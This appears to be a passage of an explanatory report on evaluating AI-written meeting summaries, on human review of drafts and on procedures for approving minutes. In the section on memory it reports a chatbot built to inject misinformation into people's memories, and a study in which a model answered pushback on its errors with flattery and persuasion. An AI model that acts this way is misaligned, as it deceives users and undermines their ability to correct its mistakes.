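Splitting a summary into separate claims can hide some errors, however. One claim in the supplier draft is "The switch is to happen in March", which Dana's opening question appears to support. A checker could pass it without considering Mei's condition, because the condition isn't part of the claim. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* makes a similar point about facts so small that they lose their context, and pairs each claim with the least context a reader needs to understand it.

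A completeness check could still catch the omission, but only if Mei's condition is on the list of key facts. If a language model wrote the list and left the condition out, neither check will catch the omission.

### Asking about each kind of error

An LLM judge can check for broader problems, such as whether a summary credits statements to the right people. MESA, an evaluator for meeting summaries built by Kirstein and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to check for eight types of error separately. For each type, the model lists passages that might contain the error, decides which of them do and how serious the errors are, and then gives a score from 0 to 5. In the full version, three more copies of the model challenge the answer at each step, and another combines their comments. The researchers also used human ratings to write feedback for MESA on where to change its behavior.

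They tested MESA on 170 summaries from QMSum Mistake. In the table, balanced accuracy averages how often MESA flagged summaries with an error and how often it cleared summaries without one, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracy figures are for a version without the challengers. The last two columns show how closely a judge's lower scores matched the errors people had marked, with 1 as a perfect match. G-Eval is an earlier LLM judge.

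| Error type | Balanced accuracy | Correlation, G-Eval | Correlation, best MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 95.3% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Repetition | 94.1% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Bad language | 90.4% | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Incoherence | 90.1% | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Wrong order or structure | 89.2% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Wrong attribution or reference | 89.0% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Irrelevance | 87.4% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Hallucination | 77.6% | 0.26 | 0.33 |

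MESA beat G-Eval on every error type, but its correlations were highest for repetition and incoherence, which readers can see for themselves. Its accuracy was lowest on hallucination.

An accuracy of 77.6% would produce many false alarms. Suppose one summary in five contains an invented claim, and MESA is equally accurate on flawed and sound summaries. Out of 100 summaries, it would flag about 16 of the 20 flawed ones and 18 of the 80 sound ones. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, and it would miss about four flawed summaries.

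Even after feedback from human ratings, MESA also scored wrong attributions and references as more severe than people did, by about 2.5 points on average on a scale that goes up to 5. A newer model would probably be a better judge, but newer summaries probably contain subtler errors too. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* describes a later version of MESA, for summaries tailored to one reader, that reached 91.7% balanced accuracy on factual errors in a test of only 48 summaries.

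### When a judge's score barely moves

A judge's overall score can also hide large differences. In OSynth, Porada and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores as a judge with exact measures based on the known truth. When OpenAI's system received voice samples and company documents as well as the audio, its results for task owners and spoken numbers each improved by about 20 percentage points, but the judge's faithfulness score rose by only 0.3 points, or 7.5% of its 1-to-5 scale. With Gemini's system, the judge's score fell slightly even though every exact measure improved.

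The comparison is slightly unfair because the judge model was instructed to ignore who said what, and the figure for numbers describes the transcript, not the summary. Still, the faithfulness scores alone don't show most of the improvement. The extra information also helped according to a second judge model, but that model used the scale differently, so a 3.4 out of 5 from one vendor may not mean the same as a 3.4 from another.

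Ordinary meetings don't come with a known truth, so exact comparison requires simulated or scripted ones.

### How a checklist changes the pass mark

A judge can answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each summary and pass only the summaries that satisfy all of them, instead of giving an overall score. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tested lists of different lengths on 146 summaries of 38 chats and meetings. People had labeled half of the summaries consistent with the conversation and half inconsistent. Some of the errors were tiny. In one chat, Ann asks Mike to buy butter, but a faulty summary says ghee.

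| Number of questions | What the added questions cover | Acceptable summaries passed | Faulty summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one overall verdict) | | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 | Unsupported claims, contradictions, attribution | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 | Exact details, certainty and status, negations and conditions | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 | Causes and order, degree of agreement, tone, wrongly merged items | 76.7% | 83.6% |

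With all ten questions, the judge caught more of the faulty summaries but rejected nearly a quarter of the acceptable ones. The results don't show how much of this was due to the questions about attribution or certainty. Some of the wrong rejections come simply from asking more questions. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of good summaries, and these mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good summaries pass all ten (0.95¹⁰), even though each question looks reasonable on its own.

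When a model revised the ten questions using 46 of the human-labeled summaries, the pass rate for acceptable summaries among the other 100 rose from 72.5% to 78.4%. The researchers then asked a model to review the new list for gaps, without giving it more labels. It added questions about decisions reported without their conditions and about plans that changed later in the conversation, and it made several others stricter. The pass rate for acceptable summaries fell to 54.9%.

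A secretary would want to check those additions, so the stricter list isn't necessarily worse for minutes. A summary counted as "acceptable" here if it was consistent with the conversation, even if it left things out. A board might put up with false alarms to catch a missing condition, but a company that automatically rejects every failed summary might not.

In the paper's main experiment, on security reports, changing the judge model usually moved the pass rate by only a few points, while changing the questions could move it from 2% to 100%. All the judges were Claude models, so models from other families might differ more. Still, a buyer can probably learn more from a vendor's list of questions than from which judge model the vendor uses.

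### Finding mistakes, then rewriting

In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check the QMSum Mistake summaries for nine types of error, one type at a time, and explain its answers. Accuracy ranged from 72.0% for hallucination to 95.5% for repetition. Always answering "yes" would have scored 62.0% on hallucination, only 10 percentage points lower. When a single prompt covered all nine types, accuracy on hallucination was at most 59.0%, which is worse than always answering "yes".

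Another copy of GPT-4 then used the explanations to rewrite the flawed summaries. GPT-4 also ranked 20 versions: the originals, the human-written summaries, and these and other rewrites. The originals had an average rank of 6.75, and the best rewriting method improved this to 3.75, slightly better than the human-written summaries at 4.04. The researchers compared a sample of the rankings with people's judgments and found that they agreed well.

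Much of the improvement probably came from having a better model do the writing, since GPT-3.5 and weaker models wrote the original summaries. When GPT-4 received only the summary, the transcript and an instruction to refine the summary, the average rank improved to 4.82, nearly two-thirds of the total gain.

The rankings also don't measure how many invented claims survived. Rewriting can even add some. When the researchers supplied both explanations and suggested corrections, the two sometimes contradicted each other, and wrong information ended up in the summary. A secretary who uses such a tool should see what it changed, because it could replace a correct sentence with a false one.

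### Checking the facts before writing

FRAME, the system presented in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, tries to prevent errors instead. It works in four stages:

1. A model extracts facts from the transcript, and a further check removes unsupported ones and adds missing ones.
2. The model labels each fact as a decision, an action item, an insight or context, and rates its importance. It keeps about 40% of them.
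3. It arranges the most important facts into an outline.
4. It writes the summary from the outline, using only the facts it kept.

The researchers compared FRAME's summaries with ones GPT-4o wrote directly, using MESA's scale, on which lower is better. On 50 meetings from the same collection as QMSum Mistake, the median scores for hallucination and omission both fell from 3 to 1 with FRAME. On 50 artificial meetings, both fell from 4 to 1. FRAME's summaries still had median scores of 3 for incoherence and wrong order in both sets.

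The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the judge was again GPT-4o, which had also written the summaries, and hallucination is the error MESA detects least well. But the drop is large enough that some of it is probably real. Judging the summaries by word overlap would have led to the opposite conclusion, since ROUGE-1 on the first set of meetings fell from 37.7 to 22.9 on a 100-point scale.

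The fact-checking step contributed little. It revised only 8 of 150 facts, one of them unnecessarily, and removing it made no measurable difference with GPT-4o. The benefit seems to come mainly from selecting and organizing facts before writing.

FRAME may suit minutes less well than these scores suggest. Its instructions filter out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...", which could also remove Luis's doubt about price. None of its four labels fits a conditional agreement. If the model labels the supplier switch a decision, the switch becomes a main point in the outline, and Mei's condition stays in only if the model kept it as context. Adding labels for proposals and conditional agreements would be sensible.

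### Labels that say "[Not Sure]"

Software could also leave doubtful passages in the draft and flag them. *Meetalk* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns the layout and style of a user's earlier minutes. It sorts each piece of the transcript into a section of the new minutes, then writes the sections one by one. It marks uncertain placements with a red "[Not Sure]" label for the user to review.

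Eighteen people made minutes from recordings of familiar kinds of meeting, such as legal consultations and sales pitches, using both Meetalk and a commercial speech recognizer combined with ChatGPT. On average, they rated Meetalk's accuracy 4.00 out of 5, compared with 2.89 for the other method, and finished about a third faster with Meetalk. The participants didn't count errors, though, and Meetalk's minutes were much longer, which may have made them seem more careful. The study didn't test the labels separately from Meetalk's other features.

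A "[Not Sure]" label is also easy to misread. In the supplier meeting, it might appear because the software can't tell whether Dana's last remark belongs under "Suppliers" or "Next meeting". It wouldn't indicate doubt about whether the team decided anything. Participants' ratings of trustworthiness rose from 2.89 to 4.78, even more than their ratings of accuracy. If users assume that unlabeled text is correct, the labels could make them less likely to notice an invented decision.

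### What a transcript can't settle

All of these checks treat the transcript as correct, so they miss any error that a draft copies from it. They can also mark correct statements as errors. If the transcript attributes Tom's offer to Dana, a draft that correctly names Tom would fail, and a tool that rewrites summaries might change the name to Dana. Similarly, a checker using the OSynth transcript that had "PAX eight" for "pacs.008" could flag the correct term as invented.

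Even a perfect transcript wouldn't show what Dana meant by "OK". Adding more judges doesn't help much, because they would all interpret the same 40 words. Ten judges may agree that the team decided only because they share a habit of reading "OK" as agreement. A split among them would be more useful, because the secretary would then know which item to ask about.

### Links to the recording

A notetaker can link each decision in a draft to the place in the recording where the group discussed it, which helps people catch mistakes in the transcript. Somebody who clicks on "Dana will handle the contract" can hear Tom making the offer, even if the transcript attributes it to Dana. Listening to half a minute of audio is also much more practical than replaying an hour.

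But the link has to cover enough of the conversation. A clip that starts with Dana's question and stops after Tom's "Sounds good" would seem to confirm that the team had agreed to switch, because it leaves out the condition Mei added a few seconds later. Some decisions would need several links because people settled different parts at different times. If the group changed its mind half an hour later, a link to the original discussion would make an outdated decision look well supported.

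Links also can't help readers find a decision that the draft left out, since there is nothing to click on. They don't settle what people meant, either. Dana and Luis could listen to the whole exchange together and still disagree about what she meant by "OK".

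## How well can participants check a draft?

Software can't determine what a group meant, so the usual advice is to have someone who attended the meeting review the draft. This works if the reviewer remembers the meeting well, takes the time to check, and can read the draft without it changing what they remember. Research gives reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

### What a reviewer has to do

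Suppose the four people from the supplier meeting each open the AI-generated draft, which reads, "The team decided to switch supplier in March. Dana will handle the contract."

One part of checking a draft is noticing false statements. Tom and Dana should both spot the error in the second sentence, because it concerns them and Tom remembers offering. Mei and Luis may miss it.

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, which readers can compare with what they remember. To notice an omission, a reader has to recall that part of the meeting unprompted and then realize that the draft leaves it out. Tom can read the first sentence, agree that the supplier and the month are right, and never think of the security review. Mei is the most likely to notice that her own condition is missing, so the check may depend on whether she reads the draft. Anyone who left early, as Copilot users may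 do slightly more often, can't check the draft's account of the end of the meeting from memory.

Mei remembers saying "only if", but the draft reports a firm decision. She may have missed the others settling the matter, or she may have been less clear than she thought. To object, she has to trust a slightly vague memory over a fluent document that her colleagues have already accepted.

Participants sometimes notice what a draft leaves out. When Asthana and colleagues showed Microsoft employees recaps of their own meetings, one noticed that the notes omitted a long discussion that had ended in a decision to use the smaller dataset. But of the four participants who managed to add something to the short list of highlights, three had to look at the transcript to think of anything.

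### Reading a wrong summary can change what people remember

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how a misleading summary affects the memory of someone who saw the event. Participants watched one of two animated clips, about 25 seconds long, in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign at the junction and the other had a yield sign.

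Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary of the clip and took a memory test of 12 two-choice questions. One question asked which sign had been at the junction. Some participants read a summary that named the right sign, and others read one that named the wrong sign.

Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one and the 50% expected from guessing. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 331 people finished both sessions, that 328 of them passed the attention checks, and that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Of the participants, 96.6% knew whether the clip took place by day or at night, so they hadn't simply forgotten it.

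In the study covered by Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. This made no difference, and neither did participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it. Labeling a recap "AI-generated" is more honest than omitting the label, but it probably won't protect anyone's memory.

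Everyone in the experiment read a summary, so the result doesn't show how well people would have remembered the sign without one. Some may not have noticed the sign and may have taken their answer from the summary, which would then have filled a gap in their memory rather than overwritten it. Either way, a reviewer of minutes who mistakes the draft's version for a memory will approve it.

Sim and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarize each clip five times, with instructions to write at least 300 factual, neutral words. Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The summaries left out 51.6% of the central details on average, and each contained at least seven mistakes. These rates shouldn't be applied to meeting notes, since interpreting a short animation is a different task from summarizing a transcript.

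The two parts of the study also don't fully match, because the errors in the memory test came from the researchers rather than the models. The researchers edited AI-written text so that it named the wrong sign. The experiment therefore shows the effect of one plausible false detail, but not of an omission, which is the most common error in meeting summaries. Few people would forget a collision because a summary left it out, but people might well forget a condition on a supplier contract.

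*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) included the comparison that Sim and colleagues' experiment lacked. Its 180 participants read articles on subjects such as a shoplifting case and Thai politics, and were then divided into five groups. One group did nothing more, one read an honest summary, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the material with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. Participants then took a test in which five of the 15 questions concerned the false information, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

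The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. People who talked to the misleading chatbot also remembered less of the correct information. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, misled participants were less confident about the true things they remembered. That could be a problem for somebody like Mei, who needs confidence in a correct memory to challenge the draft.

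The researchers had set up the chatbot to slip in false claims, as a malicious one might, which no notetaker is designed to do. But some meeting assistants answer questions about what happened, and Khairy and colleagues' tests show that the models behind such assistants can get the answers wrong. Arguing with the model may not help. In a Harvard study described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output, and the more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. A secretary who wants to know whether the team decided to switch supplier would do better to ask Dana or play the recording before asking the software that wrote the draft.

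### Would the same thing happen with minutes?

One experiment tested people's memory of a clip they had watched, and the other of articles they had read. Neither used meetings, and the effect would apply to meetings only if several things were true.

To mislead a reader, the error would have to concern something they hadn't paid close attention to. A road sign in the background of an accident, for example, is easy to forget. Mei thought of her condition herself and said it aloud, so a draft is unlikely to make her believe she never set one. It could more easily mislead Tom, who was probably thinking about the contract. Most of what anyone hears at a meeting is other people's remarks, so there are many opportunities for this kind of mistake.

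An error in a draft may also mislead participants more once their memory of the meeting has faded. A 1978 series of experiments by Loftus, Miller and Burns used the same two road signs with 1,242 participants. SmarterArticles recounts that misleading information did more damage when people received it just before the memory test than right after the event. A recap read seconds after the call may therefore be fairly safe, but a draft that board members first open a month later, just before approving it, is closer to the conditions that did the most harm.

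Sim and colleagues had people read a summary but didn't ask them to correct it. Their findings apply to checking minutes only if readers are about as easily influenced when looking for mistakes as when just reading. A secretary who expects errors might do better, but would still have to remember what was correct.

Finally, the other people at the meeting would have to fail to correct the mistake. Participants in the experiments worked alone, whereas Tom has three colleagues who heard the same conversation. This is the best reason to expect less distortion with minutes than in the experiments. But if all four read the same draft before comparing memories, they may come to share its mistake, and their agreement would then not be independent evidence that the draft is right.

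The effect probably carries over to small details and other people's remarks, particularly after a delay. It is less likely to change people's memory of a decision they argued about.

### Do people check at all?

Axios mentions a March 2026 paper which found that service workers didn't check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. The paper appears to be *When Humans Stop Thinking* by Le and Kunz (2026), who study what they call AI complacency, an employee's tendency to neglect checking AI output intentionally, even when it contains systematic errors.

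Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants. Only one, with 160 people, used service employees, so "service workers" describes the evidence loosely. The main cause they identify, a lack of "monitoring accountability", is more specific than Axios's version. People skip the check when nobody holds them responsible for it. In a summary on the website of SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, they add that fluent output gives people a false sense of security, and that the problem isn't a lack of technical skill.

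If this holds for minutes, ending a recap with a request for everyone to review it won't achieve much. Making one person responsible for the text should do more.

Surveys also suggest that unchecked AI output is common. In one by Resume Now, which sells résumé-writing tools, 35% of workers said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that a much larger survey, of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, found complacent over-reliance on AI to be common. In the same survey, 55% said they had passed off AI-generated material as their own. When somebody does this with minutes, colleagues may assume a person has already thought about every line, and so read the minutes less carefully.

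Both surveys cover AI use in general, and people may not report their own checking accurately. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes a more direct method, in which the system logs what participants verify while they work on a literature review under different levels of time pressure. The AI output they work with can include made-up citations and misleading conclusions. A notetaking company could similarly plant an error in the draft minutes of a scripted meeting and record whether reviewers opened the relevant part of the transcript before accepting the draft.

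People who skip the check aren't always being careless. As Axios points out, double-checking can use up the hours that the tool saved.

### How seven people edited their own recaps

For Asthana and colleagues' study, seven Microsoft employees each brought the transcript of a meeting they had attended one to two weeks earlier. Most of these meetings were hour-long research discussions between two or three people. One participant had been driving during the meeting and could pay only partial attention. In a 90-minute interview, each person looked for what mattered in a recap of their meeting, chose what to share, added missing items, fixed mistakes and deleted whatever seemed irrelevant.

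Six of the seven participants were comfortable adding to the short list of highlights or editing it, even when they were unsure or didn't clearly remember the meeting. They were much more careful about deleting. One said, "I might delete something that is important to others." The prototype had no way to restore a deleted item, which may partly explain this caution.

These habits are the opposite of what a shared record needs. When reviewers edit something they aren't sure about, they put a guess into the text, where it looks as reliable as everything else. A false statement may survive because nobody wants to be the one to remove it. A button that marks an item as disputed but leaves the original wording visible would suit a hesitant reviewer better than editing or deleting.

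A deletion is also hard for others to interpret. Participants said they might delete a task because it was finished, duplicated another one, or was wrong. If Tom deletes "Dana will handle the contract", Dana can't tell whether he is correcting the record or tidying it up.

The participants were good at noticing errors about themselves. Four found that the software had used the wrong pronoun for them, an error that was more common with non-Western names. Some considered this minor, and others felt uncomfortable.

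Five participants wanted to edit the highlights with colleagues, so that everyone could see the changes and agree on the important tasks. They preferred the short list for this. None of them would have used the longer account in chapters to share decisions or hold people to their tasks, apparently because it was too wordy.

Four people, however, found the chapters easier to edit than the list of highlights. In the list, a participant could open only three utterances on either side of an item, which wasn't always enough to show how the group had reached a decision. The chapters put each note in the context of the discussion around it. Three people edited them without going back to the transcript. One participant said that looking at a chapter made that part of the meeting easy to recall.

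Sim and colleagues' results make this ease less reassuring. A chapter may help people remember what happened, or it may give them a version that they mistake for a memory. Asthana and colleagues didn't measure whether the edits made the recaps more accurate, so their study can't show which happened. They also used small models, partly because the meetings were confidential. Current software makes fewer obvious mistakes, so reviewers have less to fix but also fewer reminders to doubt the draft.

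### Ways to organize a review

An organization has to choose who reviews the draft, when they do it, and what they compare it with.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named owner | Somebody is answerable for the text | Relies on one person's memory | Accountability, in experiments on other work |
| All participants | Each can spot what is missing from their own part | Everybody may leave it to somebody else | Shared tools, for how people used and rated them |
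| Read the draft, then recall | Quick | The draft may influence the memory | In experiments with clips and articles |
| Recall, then read the draft | Keeps memories independent | Takes a few extra minutes | Something similar, with medical students |
| Compare with the recording | Shows who said what | Slow, and can't settle what people meant | How people looked up transcripts, but not how many errors they caught |

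In the medical example, a Yale study described by Axios, first-year students revised their own clinical notes using AI-generated drafts and generally maintained the notes' quality. The AI drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A student who has already written down the duration can see that it's missing from the draft, but a reader without notes is likely to overlook the omission.

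How software asks people what they remember may also affect how well they can check a draft. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a statement with help from GPT. The study compared the default model with a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. With the guided version, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall better. With the default version, those who thought they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. The study was small, and nobody wrote a statement without GPT, so it can't show whether either version was better than writing unaided. It suggests that software should ask a reviewer what happened before offering an answer.

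Whether one person or everybody should check the draft depends partly on who will actually do it. *AutoMeet* reports a survey of people in automotive engineering that put the share of meetings with any minutes at 38.5%. Asked why minutes don't get written or used, eight people said that it's hard to take part in a discussion and write it up at the same time, and six said that nobody had clearly defined whose job it was. Software helps with the first problem but could make the second worse, because a draft now appears even if nobody is responsible for it.

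Adding reviewers may not help much if each one relaxes because others are also checking. As an invented example, if four people work independently and each has a 40% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one catches it is 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). If relaxing lowers each person's chance to 20%, the group's chance falls to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), which is worse than one careful owner with a 70% chance.

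Some tools let everybody correct the record during the meeting, before memories fade. *Minuteman* (2023) describes software that writes a new summary point whenever enough conversation has built up, while participants correct the transcript and the minutes in shared editors. The software never changes a point that somebody has edited, so it can't overwrite corrections. This is sensible, but it can leave the minutes out of date when the group changes its mind. If Mei adds her condition to the supplier item and the team drops the supplier twenty minutes later, her corrected point stays as it is until a person updates it.

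*MeetScript* (2023) tested a live transcript that everyone in a video meeting could highlight, tag and comment on. Compared with groups using Zoom and Otter.ai, its users were more inclined to see their teammates' annotations as contributions to the conversation. They also understood individual members' ideas better, and the researchers found partial support for the claim that they better understood how the group had reached its decision. But people mostly used "like" and "highlight", which take the least effort. A "like" on a line of minutes could mean that the line is accurate, that the idea is good, or only that someone has read it, so a secretary shouldn't count it as a correction or an approval.

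Combining these designs would probably work better than using any of them alone. Before opening the draft, each participant could spend two minutes listing the decisions, tasks and conditions they remember, much as Kim and Shah's volunteers did for decisions. One named owner would then compare the lists with the draft and play the recording only where they differ.

For the supplier meeting, Tom's list would show him handling the contract, and Mei's would include the security review. A quick check of the recording would confirm that both are right and the draft is wrong. If Dana's list has "switching in March" and Luis's has "price still open", the owner will have to ask them what the team agreed.

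## What procedure should turn a draft into minutes of record?

Even after the owner of the supplier draft has asked all four people what they agreed and corrected every mistake, the text is still only draft minutes until somebody with the authority to approve it does so. Clubs, councils and companies had procedures for approving minutes long before notetaking software existed. These procedures differ mainly in who checks the text and how long after the meeting they check it.

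### Approval at the next meeting

Under Robert's Rules, the secretary reads the draft aloud or circulates it beforehand, and the chair asks for corrections. If anyone objects to a correction, the members treat the correction like an amendment to a motion. When there are no more corrections, the chair declares the minutes approved. Members can postpone this step or send the draft to a committee, but they can't vote against the minutes. They can properly object only by offering a correction, as National Parliamentarian's *Questions & Answers* explains. Robert's Rules of Order (2020) dropped a statement that members normally approve minutes by unanimous consent, because approval never properly involves a vote.

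Limiting discussion of the minutes to their accuracy stops people from reopening a decision they regret. Civility, which teaches minute-taking, points out that a group can't undo what happened at a meeting by declining to approve the minutes. In England, Hartlepool Borough Council's *Constitution Part 4* allows councillors to discuss nothing about the minutes except their accuracy.

How a correction is recorded depends on whether members make it before or after approving the minutes. According to Robert's Rules of Order's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the secretary makes corrections before approval directly in the text, and records in the next meeting's minutes only that members approved the earlier ones "as corrected". Correcting approved minutes takes a formal motion, and the secretary includes its exact wording in the minutes of the meeting where it is adopted. The old text stays as it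 was, perhaps with a note in the margin. A later reader can therefore see how approved minutes changed but not how the draft did. That is a drawback if software wrote the draft and the organization wants to assess it.

The weakness of this procedure is delay, since a board that meets monthly checks its minutes a month later, when memories have faded. Robert's Rules warns against leaving an annual meeting's minutes until the next annual meeting. Adams Stirling's *Approving HOA Annual Meeting Minutes*, written for homeowners' associations, suggests that the board approve them at its first regular meeting afterward. Members who missed the meeting may also help correct its minutes. They can spot a confusing sentence, but they can't check it against their own memory of the meeting.

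Under Robert's Rules of Order, this check can come so late because there is also an early one. The chair states each motion aloud, and after that the whole assembly must adopt any amendment, by a vote or by unanimous consent. If the supplier team had worked this way, Mei would have moved to add "if the security review clears", and Dana couldn't have accepted this on her own as a "friendly amendment". The team would have accepted or rejected the condition, and the secretary would have had the exact words. Most workplace meetings produce no such text, so their only check is the weaker one, approving a recap weeks later.

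### What the chair's signature adds

The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires companies to record minutes of all proceedings at directors' meetings and keep them for at least ten years (section 248). If the minutes appear to be authenticated by the chair of that meeting or the next one, they are evidence of what happened (section 249). Until proven otherwise, the law also presumes that the directors properly called and held the meeting, that the recorded proceedings took place, and that any appointments are valid.

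Councils in England and Wales have a similar rule under the *Local Government Act 1972*. Whoever presides at the meeting or the next suitable one signs the minutes, and a court then accepts them as evidence without further proof.

These rules give one signature a lot of weight. Sections 248 and 249 don't require the other directors to read the text, though a company's own rules may. Whoever presides at the next council meeting may have missed the last one. Once signed, a minute is harder to challenge, even if it is wrong. If the supplier team were a company's board and Dana signed the machine's draft, the unconditional switch would be on record as the directors' decision, and Luis would need evidence that it wasn't.

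### Writing the minute during the meeting

Quakers in Britain agree on each minute, without voting, before moving to the next item. The clerk, who runs the meeting, listens for the point at which people seem united, drafts a minute while they wait, and offers it to them. Quaker Faith and Practice's *General counsel on church affairs* says this is "only a draft minute until the meeting has accepted it as its own", and that acceptance must be "a deliberate act". Since silence doesn't necessarily mean consent, the clerk should give people who disagreed earlier a chance to say whether they can now accept the wording.

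The same chapter discourages clerks from writing minutes afterward for a later meeting to accept, because different people may attend. New England Yearly Meeting, a Quaker body in the United States, likewise says that no group is better prepared to approve a minute than the one that has just reached unity. In Friends Journal's *Reading Minutes Aloud*, an American clerk adds that hours or weeks later, it may be hard to separate "what we said and what we wish we had said".

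A draft minute can also show people what they haven't settled. If Dana had read out "The team will switch supplier in March", Mei could have asked about the security review and Luis about the price while everyone still remembered the conversation.

The American clerk admits that waiting for the text can feel like a waste of time when the agenda is full, that some good writers find it daunting to be watched, and that a hurried clerk may make small changes to a clumsy minute that needs rewriting. Software could help by putting a proposed sentence on a screen within seconds. This seems a better use for it than writing a recap after everyone has left, though a fluent sentence might tempt tired people to agree too quickly.

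Boards shouldn't copy British Quakers' approach to dissent, however, because a director who opposes a risky purchase needs that opposition on record. *Who can make a good clerk?*, from the Quaker study centre Woodbrooke, explains that British Quakers don't let individuals stand aside from a minute the meeting has accepted. Some Quaker bodies elsewhere allow individuals to stand aside, and they record it.

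Nobody appears to have measured how many errors each procedure catches, so the comparison below is a judgement based on who checks the text and when.

| Procedure | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at the next meeting | Wrong names and votes, and errors about a member's own motion | Missing conditions and other people's remarks |
| Chair's signature | Whatever the chair happens to notice | Anything the chair misunderstood |
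| Minute agreed during the meeting | Proposals recorded as decisions, missing conditions, unclear wording | Dissent, and a change of mind later in the meeting if nobody writes a new minute |

### Two disputes over a record

Vancouver used a recording to settle a question about its council minutes. On March 10, 2026, Councillor Maloney asked about a possible correction to the minutes of a February 24 council meeting, in an item on roads and sidewalks. Three weeks later, the city clerk, Katrina Leckovic, replied in an email, *Review of February 24, 2026 Council Meetings Minutes* (2026), that staff had watched the video and found the minutes accurate. The minutes included the mayor's motion as submitted, and then as the council had amended and adopted it.

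The city had kept the video, so staff could check the minutes, and the check was conclusive because there was a motion to compare them with. If the email had linked to the relevant part of the video, the councillor could have checked the staff's conclusion in a few minutes.

A machine's transcript did much worse in a federal court in California. In *Camarillo Hospitality v. G6 Hospitality*, a franchisee accused its franchisor of withholding money from online bookings in defiance of a court order. The court told the two sides to meet and narrow their dispute. The notetaking app Otter automatically transcribed their video call, and the franchisee filed the transcript as evidence that the franchisor had admitted breaking the order. The franchisor's lawyer objected that the call was recorded without his consent, in violation of California law.

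On April 24, 2026, Judge Jennifer Thurston refused to consider the transcript because "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness", as quoted in the blog post *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*. The court concluded that both sides were generally unfamiliar with how Otter worked, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt*. The franchisee largely got what it wanted without the transcript. The court ordered the franchisor to release $406,958 within 48 hours or explain why it shouldn't be held in contempt.

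Courts do not necessarily reject a transcript because it was prepared with AI. A year earlier, another California judge, Kin (2025), in a *Tentative Ruling*, dismissed an objection to such a transcript. The objecting side had argued that the technology was not well established for this purpose and that AI was known to hallucinate. The ruling was tentative and concerned a different kind of transcript, but it is easy to reconcile with the later one. General arguments about the software's reliability may not be enough to keep a transcript out or to get one admitted. An organization that might need to rely on a transcript should have someone who can explain how the software made it and confirm that they compared the important parts with the recording.

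### What lawyers tell boards

Most legal advice allows boards to use AI drafts, but with caution. The American law firm Debevoise, in *AI Can Draft Board Minutes—But Should It?* (2025), says companies shouldn't treat AI transcripts and summaries as final. It recommends that the secretary of the meeting, or a delegate, revise them before circulating them, and then adopt them as accurate, complete and fit for purpose. In Britain, Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) concludes that the risks shouldn't rule the tools out entirely.

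Australian advice sounds more reluctant. Two professional bodies for directors and company secretaries issued a joint statement, *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025). As summarized in MinterEllison's *AICD and Governance Institute*, the statement says the key question is whether and when boards should use AI for minutes, not whether they can. White & Case's *AI in the Boardroom* also reports that companies are generally hesitant.

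Debevoise's advice sensibly makes one person answerable for the text, but a secretary who has only a polished draft and a fading memory may accept a mistake in good faith. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland also advises minute-takers to ask for clarification during the meeting (*What are minutes and why do we need them?*, 2024). This is useful because asking "Did we just agree that?" takes a few seconds in the room, while settling the point a week later may take several emails.

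Some items aren't suitable for an AI notetaker. Debevoise gives ongoing litigation, strategic plans and sensitive regulatory matters as examples. A company can lose its right to keep legal advice confidential if it lets a third party's software listen to that advice, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Somebody has to turn the software off for those items and take notes by hand.

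### Should the recording be kept?

One reason to keep a recording is that people can use it to correct the minutes. Without one, Tom has only his word as evidence that he offered to handle the contract and that the draft is wrong. A recording can also protect a board, for example by showing that directors asked hard questions before they approved a purchase.

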